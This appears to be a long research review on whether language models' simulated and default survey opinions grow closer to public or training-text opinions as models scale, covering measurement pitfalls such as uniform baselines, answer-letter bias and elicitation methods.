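A bias toward one answer letter can create a false scaling trend. Suppose 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of people choose A, B, C and D. A small model gives 85% probability to A and 5% to each other letter, while a larger one gives 40% to A and 20% to each other letter. The small model scores 0.60 on OpinionQA's measure and the larger one scores 0.90, even if neither model's answers depend on the question.

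That example goes in the opposite direction from the result for ada and davinci. Larger models generally gave flatter answers, which would have favoured davinci, so this trend can't explain why ada came closer to the public's answers. Models also differ in which answer letters they prefer, and any of these differences could easily produce a gap of 0.03. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that scale moves a model's opinions toward or away from the public's.

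### Why flat answers score well

A model that gives every option the same probability is often hard to beat. This is the uniform baseline, and it requires no knowledge of the question or the people answering it. For a group that answers 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, several possible models compare as follows:

| Model's distribution | OpinionQA score | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
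| 25/25/25/25 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10/40/40/10 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The uniform baseline ranks first on all three measures. The second model correctly favors the middle options, which most people choose, but gives them so much weight that it scores worse than the baseline, which contains no information about people's views. The third model puts all its weight on one of the two most popular answers. A model could get the same 0.70, which may look respectable, by always answering B.

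The model's score of 0.92 on guns in the earlier example is less impressive than it seems, because the uniform baseline would have scored 0.93 against the same electorate.

The baseline's score also depends on the group. It falls from 0.97 to 0.70 for a group whose answers split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the model represents the first far better, even though the only difference is that the first group is more evenly divided.

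Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found throughout their results that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. They repeated the analysis on OpinionQA's Pew questions and on about 2,300 questions from international surveys, with similar results. In the Pew polls, the groups with the most evenly spread answers were moderates among political groups, people on low incomes among income groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Over-65s and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found to be poorly represented by every model, had the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

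So base models need not have learned their views from web authors who were moderate and poor. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their findings held when they changed the prompt and the order of the options, but this check could not have revealed the problem, because randomising the order makes a model's answers more uniform.

Post-trained models were a partial exception in that their adjusted answers varied more from question to question. This suggests that the questions' content had some effect, but for most of these models the added variation did not bring the answers closer to the census. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that post-training tended to reduce the distance only in models above 70 billion parameters. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

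On the Pew questions, three large post-trained Llama models were also exceptions to the link between a group's score and the evenness of its answers, at least before the researchers adjusted for order. These models had used the most pretraining compute of all those tested. They may have begun to respond to surveys more meaningfully, but because they differ from the others in both compute and post-training, it is unclear which difference was responsible.

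### Ways of reading out an answer

So far, the model's opinion has meant the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. Researchers can instead sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a test with a biased coin. The researchers told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model assigned to the token for heads should have matched the one in the prompt, but it was often far off. The results were much closer when they asked the model for a sequence of 30 flips or for the percentages themselves.

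They then had five post-trained models simulate groups such as Democrats or the people of a particular country. The average total variation from the real answers, where lower is better, included these results:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Letter probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
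| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |

The uniform baseline scored 0.363. A researcher using letter probabilities would therefore have concluded that GPT-4 knew nothing about these groups, because it did worse than the baseline, while one who asked for percentages would have found that it knew a fair amount. On the questions that Meister and colleagues also gave to crowd workers, GPT-4's percentages were more accurate than the workers' guesses (0.204 compared with 0.250, where lower is better).

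GPT-4's letter probabilities did badly mainly because they were concentrated on one or two options. The measure penalises this heavily. A hypothetical model that always put all its probability on the group's most common answer would score about 0.71, almost twice as far off as the uniform baseline.

Adjusting the temperature can help with such overconfidence. Temperature makes a model's distribution flatter or sharper without changing the order of the options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that if a model ranks the options wrongly, no temperature can make its distribution match the human one, even if researchers use the human answers to choose the best temperature for each question.

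Sampling whole answers from a model can understate how much people's answers vary. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models answered a psychological questionnaire with five options per item. When they were given no description of a person to imitate, 60% of their answers were the midpoint and the rest were the two extremes. Changing the temperature did not produce the other two options. The answers had an entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. Giving a model one set of a person's earlier answers raised the entropy to 2.01 bits.

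*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods for getting survey answers from language models. It tested eight methods on ten post-trained models, generating 32 million answers. The models received descriptions of real survey respondents and predicted each person's vote or opinion. Some methods let a model write freely, then had the same model sort its text into one of the survey's options. Others restricted the model to the valid options or asked it for a probability for each.

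Stated probabilities consistently matched the answers of groups such as women or the residents of a state well. Compared with letter probabilities, they reduced total variation by about 0.2 to 0.3 for two German elections, but by very little for the 2016 US election. Free writing also did well in several cases, but it took far more computation and had no consistent advantage. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which Ahnert and colleagues cite, found that a model's most probable letter often differs from the answer it gives when it can write a full reply.

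*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models did better when they stated percentages, but models specially trained to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when researchers sampled individual answers. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second by sampling and last by stated percentages.

Almost all of this evidence comes from post-trained models, and base models may differ. Pretraining directly rewards accurate next-token probabilities, so there is more reason to trust the probabilities a base model assigns to answer letters, provided it can follow the question format. Post-training changes those probabilities for other purposes.

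### What a model states and what it answers

A model's estimate of what people think can differ from its own answers to the same questions, so researchers should not always ask for percentages.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the percentages a model states for each answer option with the probabilities it assigns to the options' letters. They asked three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, on behalf of people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest letter probability. On those questions, the stated percentages could match a country's survey results very closely even though the model, asked for a single answer, would usually choose a different option.

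The stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on OpinionQA's measure, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for letter probabilities. The difference was mostly due to the shape of the distributions. When Liu and colleagues looked only at each method's top-ranked option, the two methods were about equally close to people's most common answer. With no country named, the letter probabilities had a normalised entropy of 0.17 to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.77 for people's answers and 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages. The letter probabilities of large post-trained models are therefore too concentrated, whereas those of the 2023 base models were nearly uniform. The percentages that large post-trained models state are a little too flat.

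This flatness means the uniform baseline is still a problem in 2026. When Liu and colleagues asked Olmo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its answers among 66 countries and regions. The model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' survey answers happen to be unusually evenly spread, so a uniform distribution also matches them well.

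One way to see this is to ask how much of the distance between the uniform baseline's score and a perfect score the model covers:

| Country | Olmo 3.1 32B | Uniform baseline | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The United States and Mongolia have almost identical values in the first column. After allowing for the baseline, the model does much better on the United States, as one would expect from its training text.

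Liu and colleagues propose mixing the distribution from the letter probabilities with the distribution from the stated percentages. The result mostly keeps the top answer from the letter probabilities and the overall shape of the stated percentages. Under this method, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for Olmo. The mixture may be useful for simulating surveys, but it makes the effect of scale harder to judge, since an improvement could come from either distribution.

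They call the letter probabilities the model's behaviour and the stated percentages its knowledge. The first label is a little broad, because the probabilities only measure behaviour on multiple-choice questions. People rarely ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter, and its behaviour on those questions may not carry over to a conversation about guns.

### Whether wording affects models as it affects people

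A defender of these surveys could reply that people are also sensitive to wording and order. In written surveys they tend to choose options near the top of the list, and they tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. A model that had learned how people answer surveys should reproduce these habits, so some sensitivity could be a good sign.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes in wording affect models' answers as they affect people's, using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew's. Some pairs differed in ways known to shift people's answers. For example, one version asked whether the country had become more united or more divided since the coronavirus outbreak, and the other began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Other pairs differed only by typos or scrambled letters, which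 generally have little effect on people's answers. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question from nine models, including Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

None of the models reproduced all five of the human biases tested, and all of them changed their answers significantly in response to some of the typos. The base version of Llama 2 70B was the most human-like, but models did not become steadily more human-like with size. The preference for A that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found also differs from the human preference for early options, because it persisted when A was not listed first.

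A good OpinionQA score did not guarantee that a model would react to changes in question wording as people do. Llama 2 70B came first on both measures, but two versions of GPT-3.5 with almost the same score reacted very differently. A model could match a published result on one wording by coincidence, but one that had learned how a population answers should also get the effect of a new wording roughly right. The researchers did not ask people the altered questions, so they could check only the direction of each shift against earlier studies, not its size.

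### What a test of scale has to control for

A study of scale should compare models that differ only in size, with the same training data and the same kind of post-training, if any. OpinionQA came closest with two pairs of base models, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that AI21's smaller model may have had some instruction training.

Larger models are better at multiple-choice tests, which can look like better knowledge of public opinion. Ahnert and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer after they reversed the order of the options or replaced full-text answers with letters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they restricted models to the valid options, agreement rose from 0.18 for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to 0.49 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.74 at 32 to 70 billion. When they used ordinary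 letter probabilities instead, agreement was low at every size and showed no such rise. Whether a study finds that scale helps could therefore depend only on how it extracts the model's answers.

To check each method, researchers could put a known distribution, such as a biased coin's, in the prompt for models of every size and measure how accurately the method recovers it. If a small model can't report a distribution it has just been given, its survey answers are weak evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

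Randomising the order of options is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose that, on content alone, a small model and a large one both favour "yes" over "no" by 3 to 1, or 75%. In the small model, the label A multiplies an option's odds by 50, so "yes" gets 99.3% when it is labelled A and 5.7% when it is labelled B, for an average of 52.5%. In the large model, the label A only doubles the odds, and the average is 72.9%. The large model appears to have a much clearer opinion even though the two have identical preferences. In this simple case, averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities would recover the 3 to 1 ratio for both.

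This might account for some of the near-uniform answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in small models. The explanation is less convincing for the largest base models they tested, where the preference for A was weaker and the adjusted answers were still close to uniform.

Each score also needs a floor and a ceiling. The uniform baseline is the obvious floor, but it varies so much between groups that researchers should calculate it separately for each one. For the ceiling, Ahnert and colleagues repeatedly drew a third of the human respondents and measured how well each sample matched the full group. Reporting the average answer and the spread separately would show whether a larger model has moved closer to the public's view or only become more or less certain.

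Larger models may also memorize more published poll results. Using these results is legitimate if the aim is to simulate a population, but it can make a model seem able to predict surveys that were not in its training data. Ahnert and colleagues therefore included a survey on the 2025 German election, since most of the models they tested came out before it.

Even a study that did all this with Pew's data would measure convergence toward American adults. To find out whether models converge toward the people who wrote their training text, researchers need to know something about the opinions in that text, or to change the text and see whether the model's answers change with it.

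## Whether simulated opinions get closer to surveys as models grow

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of scale by having models simulate groups that pollsters have already surveyed. Larger models generally match the survey results more closely, but the gains vary greatly between groups and depend on how researchers ask the question.

### Eighty-five models trained on the same text

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), which compares 85 base models that share an architecture and a training corpus, a collection of filtered web text called DCLM. The models have 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters and were trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations.

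With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The suite contains several such combinations for each compute budget. Ziems and colleagues found the best model for each budget and compared these models across budgets. Scale here therefore means training compute, and a larger budget can allow both more parameters and more text. The trend is based on one point for each budget rather than 85 separate points.

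The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey from 17 countries and territories. Most are in Asia or Africa, and the United States is not among them. Each group was a narrow combination of country, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and urban or rural residence. A group's answers to a question counted only if at least 30 people in the group had answered it.

Each prompt looked like a half-completed questionnaire. It might show that a respondent from Bangladesh had ticked "Female", "Millennial", "Primary education", "Working class" and "Rural", and had called religion very important. The next question, about the importance of family, was left unanswered. This format suits a base model, which continues the questionnaire. The researchers took the model's probability for each complete option, such as "A. Very important", and calculated the KL divergence between these probabilities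 and the real group's answers.

The divergence fell steadily as compute increased. A linear fit on the logarithm of compute explained 85% of the variation (*r*² = 0.85). Ziems and colleagues conclude that models can learn to simulate surveys from ordinary web text, without training on surveys.

Some of this improvement might have little to do with knowledge of the groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that larger base models tend to spread their answers more evenly across the options, which would usually lower the divergence even if the model ignored the questionnaire. Spelling out the options may reduce the letter bias, but ruling out this explanation would require comparing the results with the uniform baseline at each budget.

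### Canada, Pakistan and Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 published base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. Since these models differ in much more than size, the researchers compared them by general ability, using a single score that combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, coding and other skills. The score captured 62% of the variation in those results. They then checked how well it predicted a model's fit with each country's survey answers.

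General ability explained 60% of the variation in fit for Canada but only 6% for Pakistan. To see whether the training text could account for such differences, the researchers counted how often ten large cities in each region appeared in a random sample of a billion tokens from DCLM.

| Region | City mentions in the sample | Variation in fit explained by general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 27,107 | 60% |
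| Pakistan | 3,627 | 6% |
| Myanmar | 761 | 8% |

Across the eight regions counted, the two measures gave similar rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. This supports the idea that general progress in AI helps most with populations that appear often in the text.

This support is fairly thin, however, because it covers only eight regions and most of the 35 models were trained on other corpora. The counts are also noisy. The researchers dropped ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, a city in both India and Pakistan, but Tunisia still had a higher count than South Korea, perhaps because one of its ten cities is Ariana, which is also the first name of a famous singer. Libya's total includes Tripoli, which is also the name of a city in Lebanon.

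A low percentage in the last column also doesn't mean that a country's simulations improve slowly. In the controlled suite, Myanmar's divergence fell very regularly with compute, with an *r*² of 0.9. The two results are compatible if fit with Myanmar depends mainly on how much text about the country a model was trained on. Among models trained on the same corpus, those with more compute were trained on more text about Myanmar, along with everything else. Among published models, a developer can raise a model's general score by adding mathematics and code to the training data, without adding anything about Myanmar.

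Fairness between populations depends on whether the gap between them closes. Held and colleagues, who built the 85-model suite, studied this in 2025 under the name "relative scaling laws". According to Ziems and colleagues, Held's team measured how disparities change with compute, using English dialects and risky AI behaviours rather than opinion surveys.

Suppose that a model's divergence is 0.30 for one country and 0.60 for another, and that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the first by 44% and the second by 21%. After a hundredfold increase, the divergences would be about 0.09 and 0.37. The model would match both countries better, and inequality between them would have fallen slightly in absolute terms, from a gap of 0.30 to 0.28. But it would have grown in relative terms, because the second country's divergence would have gone from twice the first's to about four times.

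An average over all populations would conceal this. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argued that scaling laws in general can obscure poor performance for particular communities. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) found a similar problem with safeguards when it tested how often Qwen models resisted harmful prompts about different groups. Between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the overall rate rose from 2% to 16%, but the larger model reached 31% for prompts about Black people and only 7% for those about mental disability. The smaller model's rates were more even across groups, mainly because it resisted so few harmful prompts about any of them.

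### How much compute Myanmar would need

The lowest average divergence among the 35 published models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Ziems and colleagues suggest that more compute alone could remove most of this divergence. They estimate from Myanmar's slope of −0.25 in the controlled suite that 83 times the compute would bring its divergence to about zero.

They get this number by dividing 0.48 by 0.25, which gives 1.92, and raising 10 to that power. The calculation assumes that every tenfold increase in compute subtracts 0.25 from the divergence. But the formula the paper gives for its scaling laws is a power law:

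log(loss) ≈ slope × log(compute) + constant.

If the slope of −0.25 belongs to this formula, every tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 10⁻⁰·²⁵, or about 0.56. The caption to the plots for individual regions describes the improvement as "log-linear", which could mean either. The forecasts soon part ways:

| Compute | Divergence if 0.25 is subtracted per tenfold increase | Divergence under the power law |
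|---|---|---|
| Today's best model | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

KL divergence cannot be negative, so the straight line must eventually flatten. Under the power law, using 83 times the compute would cut the error by two-thirds, and using about 8,500 times would cut it to 0.05.

Even a perfect model would show some divergence from the survey results, because those results come from samples. If 30 people answer a question with four options, random variation alone makes their answers diverge from their group's true views by about 0.05 on average, using natural logarithms. With ten options, the average is about 0.15. It is lower when more people answer.

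The published models provide a rough check on the forecast. None of them got below 0.48 for Myanmar, including Yi 1.5 34B, which was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7,000 times the largest budget in the controlled suite. The published models learned from different text, so this does not refute the trend, but it suggests that the trend may not carry over to models that developers release.

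It is also unclear how good a divergence of 0.48 is. *Speak vs. Know* put the average normalised entropy of people's answers to this survey at 0.77. With that much disagreement, a uniform guess has a divergence, using natural logarithms, of about 0.32 on a four-option question and 0.53 on a ten-option one. Narrow groups probably agree more among themselves than whole countries do, which would raise both figures. Still, the best published model may not have been far ahead of a uniform guess for Myanmar.

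Ziems and colleagues advise treating their extrapolations as indications of magnitude rather than precise forecasts. They are more confident about well-represented populations in regions like Canada and China, where they expect simulation to become cheaper, faster and more reliable than surveying people, and think researchers should start investing in it. Investing now seems premature for anything beyond pilot studies, given how far the tested models still are from the survey results.

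### SimBench

The 85-model suite contains only base models, most of them tiny by current standards. For larger and post-trained models, the broadest evidence is *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters on 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. Besides opinion surveys, the datasets cover moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. The prompt always described the people whose answers the model had to predict.

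The SimBench score has the uniform baseline built in:

score = 100 × (1 − total variation of the model ÷ total variation of the uniform baseline).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform one, the baseline, scores 0. If a group's answers split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the baseline's total variation is 0.35. A model that predicts 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% has a total variation of 0.15, so it scores 57. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the baseline's average over a whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero on questions where people's answers are perfectly even.

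Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.80, meaning it removed about two-fifths of the error of a uniform guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

Within model families, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Among post-trained Qwen2.5 models, the score was −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. If the score kept rising with the logarithm of size at the rate seen between the last two models, it would reach 50 at about 8 trillion parameters. Two points are too few for a good forecast, but they illustrate why Hu and colleagues expect diminishing returns from size alone. The base versions gained even less between 32 and 72 billion parameters, rising from 12.3 to 13.3.

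Using more compute when the model answers did not help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when it was asked to think step by step. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning poorly imitates how people answer surveys, since people often rely on quick rules of thumb.

Across eight models, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Ziems and colleagues found a similar pattern for Canada, where fit correlated more strongly with tests of everyday common sense than with tests of coding. Models may therefore improve rapidly at mathematics without improving as rapidly at predicting opinion.

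Five leading models also scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on the same questions when the prompt named a demographic group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ more than usual, so the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary survey.

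### Consensus and disagreement

Post-training improved SimBench scores on some questions and lowered them on others. To find out which, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers.

On questions where most people agreed, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. A four-option question reaches that level when the answers split roughly 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%. On more divided questions, the base models did better. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of post-training was −0.94 for averages over batches of questions, so entropy would predict the effect on a single question less well.

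Many opinion questions lie near the crossover. The World Values Survey has an average entropy of 0.77, just below it, which suggests that post-training might make little net difference on similar surveys.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each stage of training treats minority answers. Pretraining pushes a model to cover all the common answers, whereas training on a reward favours the highest-scoring answer, so a model can do well by giving that answer every time. In their statistical analysis, post-training added about 6.5 points directly, probably because models followed the instructions better, and took away 1.7 by making their predictions less spread out.

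The theory does not fit the measurements perfectly. It concerns the answers a model would give if sampled many times, but Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages. A model that produced the same text every time could still give evenly split percentages in it. The base models' advantage may also come from how their opinions were measured. Hu and colleagues read them from letter probabilities, which are often nearly uniform in base models and so happen to be close to the truth when people are divided.

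The difference in method might also explain why some small models scored worse after post-training. OLMo 2 7B scored −21.4 after post-training, below its base version, while post-trained models above 10 billion parameters mostly scored better than their base versions. A small model may have learned something about a group but still be bad at writing sensible percentages.

### Studies that found less effect of size

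*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, September 2025) tested post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It compared their answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 66 countries and regions, using OpinionQA's alignment score. Alignment rose with size, except at 1.5 billion parameters.

This experiment tested the model's estimates of opinion among people in general, rather than its default opinions. The prompt named no country and told the model to state percentages based on its "understanding of how humans may respond". It also included five examples with arbitrary percentages to show the format, and told the model not to follow them. A small model might copy them anyway, which would make it seem ignorant of public opinion.

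The same study shows that naming a country in the prompt improves alignment more for some newer models than for older ones. Telling the model to pretend to be from China raised GPT-5's alignment with Chinese answers from 0.835 to 0.895, but raised GPT-3.5's only from 0.782 to 0.785. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so the difference could come from their training rather than their scale.

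*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) found a much weaker relation between size and performance, one that was only "somewhat log-linear". Ten post-trained models, told to play an average person from each of 20 countries, answered a 24-item questionnaire about cultural values. The best model, GLM-4, had 9 billion parameters and beat others that were probably many times larger. However, several of the sizes were guesses, including 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

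The amount of web content a country has was a much better predictor of how well the models represented it. The researchers measured this by the share of the web in each country's main language, which credits all English text to the United States. The models also aligned far more closely with the United States than with any other country, so it contributes heavily to the correlation. National income also correlated strongly with alignment, and wealthier countries tend to publish more.

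Sukiennik and colleagues noticed that the models gave middling answers for every country. A country with average values, such as India, would then seem well represented by accident. They therefore scored each country by its distance from the global average divided by the models' error:

deviation ratio = distance of the country from the global average ÷ distance of the models from the country.

A model that always gave the global average would get a ratio of 1 for every country. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the models did worse on them than that baseline. It would be hard to see much benefit from model size under these conditions.

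The simulated opinions of more recent models still differ from survey results. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models each play 640 personas and answer survey questions on eight issues. On average, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the population's by 31 percentage points, and those of the much older GPT-4.1-mini differed by 30. On a question about the size of government, GPT-6-sol's personas chose one option 80% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4.1-mini's and 49% for the people Pew surveyed. No model got the direction of demographic differences right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons.

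Frontier models can simulate people less accurately than smaller models do. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated psychological experiments rather than polls. Three frontier models exaggerated the effects of the experiments more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did, and their answers were further from people's. In one experiment, each frontier model gave the same answer for every simulated participant in a condition. The paper also introduced Chiron, a version of the Qwen model adapted to human behaviour. Chiron's error in effect sizes was about a quarter of the Qwen model's.

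### Why the studies disagree

These studies differ in what they asked the models to produce, and this seems to explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | What each model produced | Measure | Effect of larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziems and colleagues | Probabilities of complete options | KL divergence | Steady gains with compute |
| Hu and colleagues | Letter probabilities or stated percentages | Improvement over the uniform baseline | Steady gains with parameters |
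| Liu and colleagues | Stated percentages | OpinionQA alignment | Gains, with one exception |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | One choice per question | Deviation ratio | Weak relation |
| *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* | One choice per persona | Gap in percentage points | No clear gain |

Larger models matched surveys more closely when researchers obtained a whole distribution of answers from the model, but scale made little difference when they collected single choices. Both studies of single choices set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of every group of Americans favours a policy. At a temperature of zero, all 640 personas would favour it, and the simulated result would be 100%. A less accurate model that estimated 55% would produce the same result.

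Comparisons that keep the model fixed confirm that the method matters. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put 84 questions from a large American election survey to GPT-4o-mini for 20 demographic groups. In some runs the model played an individual 20 times per question, and in others it stated percentages for the whole group. The stated percentages were closer to the real answers in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases, and reduced the average distance by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on China when Liu and colleagues named no country. The comparison is loose because the surveys differ, but changing the prompt can evidently matter as much as several years of progress in models.

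The choice of measure also matters, because a model could improve steadily on KL divergence but hardly at all on the deviation ratio. Flatter answers can improve a model's KL divergence score, but matching an average country by answering in the middle doesn't improve its deviation ratio.

Post-training complicates comparisons between generations of models. Ziems and colleagues left out post-trained models partly because those models' answers vary too little. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-6-sol differ in their data and post-training, and probably in their number of parameters. If the newer model knows more about Americans but also gives more uniform answers, these changes could cancel out. *Emulate or Estimate?* examines this possibility by comparing base and post-trained models.

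Differences between model families can also hide an effect of size. GLM-4's success shows that a small model with suitable training can beat larger ones from other companies, but models could still improve steadily with size within each family. Sukiennik and colleagues tested only one family, Qwen2.5, at several sizes (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters). The controlled suite and the comparisons within families are the best evidence on the effect of size itself, and larger models mostly do better in them.

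### Groups and individuals

A model can predict a group's overall answers well without accurately predicting what each member said. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested both abilities. When models stated a distribution for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, they came very close to the overall spread of answers. Their predictions of a particular person's answers at best matched simple statistical baselines and were usually worse.

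Size may do little for this harder task. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses comments by 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Each model was given a user's earlier comments and had to predict which of about six positions the user would take in a new discussion. Qwen3-8B was right 26.9% of the time, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 24.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all only moderately better than chance.

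The case for convergence to authors depends on models getting better at predicting people's opinions as they get better at predicting their text. In the same study, this did not happen when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real comments and the positions they expressed. After one pass through the data, the model's average loss on comments it had not seen fell from 4.35 to 2.51. But the versions that did best in validation identified users' positions less often than the original model did (19.5% compared with 27.8%). Some of the errors were answers that contained no usable position, so the training had partly damaged the model's ability to do the task.

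Hacker News users write text on the web, and forums like this are a common source of training text. Despite the result, models could represent these users accurately as a group, because a model could match the share of users on each side of every discussion while assigning the positions to the wrong people.

### Simulating a group without sharing its authors' views

Success at simulation is weak evidence of whose views a model has by default, because the people surveyed are often not the people who wrote the training text. Rural women in Bangladesh with a primary education have probably written very little of DCLM, but larger models became better at predicting their answers. The models must have learned this mostly from what others wrote about Bangladesh, or from broader patterns such as the link between religion and family values. The city counts have the same limitation, since they measure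 how much text mentions Lahore rather than how much of it people in Lahore wrote.

A model can also simulate groups that disagree with each other, and it cannot share the views of all of them. Suppose 80% of one group of web authors and 30% of another support a policy, and a large model simulates both groups perfectly. When the prompt names neither group, the model's answer averages the two figures, weighted by the probability it assigns to each group being the source. If the first group wrote 70% of the text, the web authors' overall figure is 65%, and the model would match it only by using the same weights. If it assigned a 90% probability to a multiple-choice question about the policy coming from the second group, its default answer would be 35%, even though both simulations were still perfect.

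Better simulation makes convergence toward the authors' views possible, because a model with no information about either group could match their combined views only by luck. But larger models could keep improving at simulation while the weight they give each group moved toward that group's share of web authors, moved away from it, or stayed the same.

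## Whether default opinions follow the training text, and more so in larger models

Few researchers have compared a model's default opinions with the opinions in its training text, partly because little of that text is public and the open collections are enormous.

### Counting political documents

The broadest comparison so far is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026). It covers three models whose training texts do not overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and then discarded anything not in English.

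Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by American standards. Their instructions gave "death tax", for example, as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, that was the final label. If the models chose opposite sides, the final label was Gemma's.

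| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2 pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, demonstrations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference comparisons | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

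Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to about 6.3, with the highest ratios in the post-training data. These ratios are based on the number of documents, so a short blog post counts as much as a book, whereas pretraining gives more weight to longer texts.

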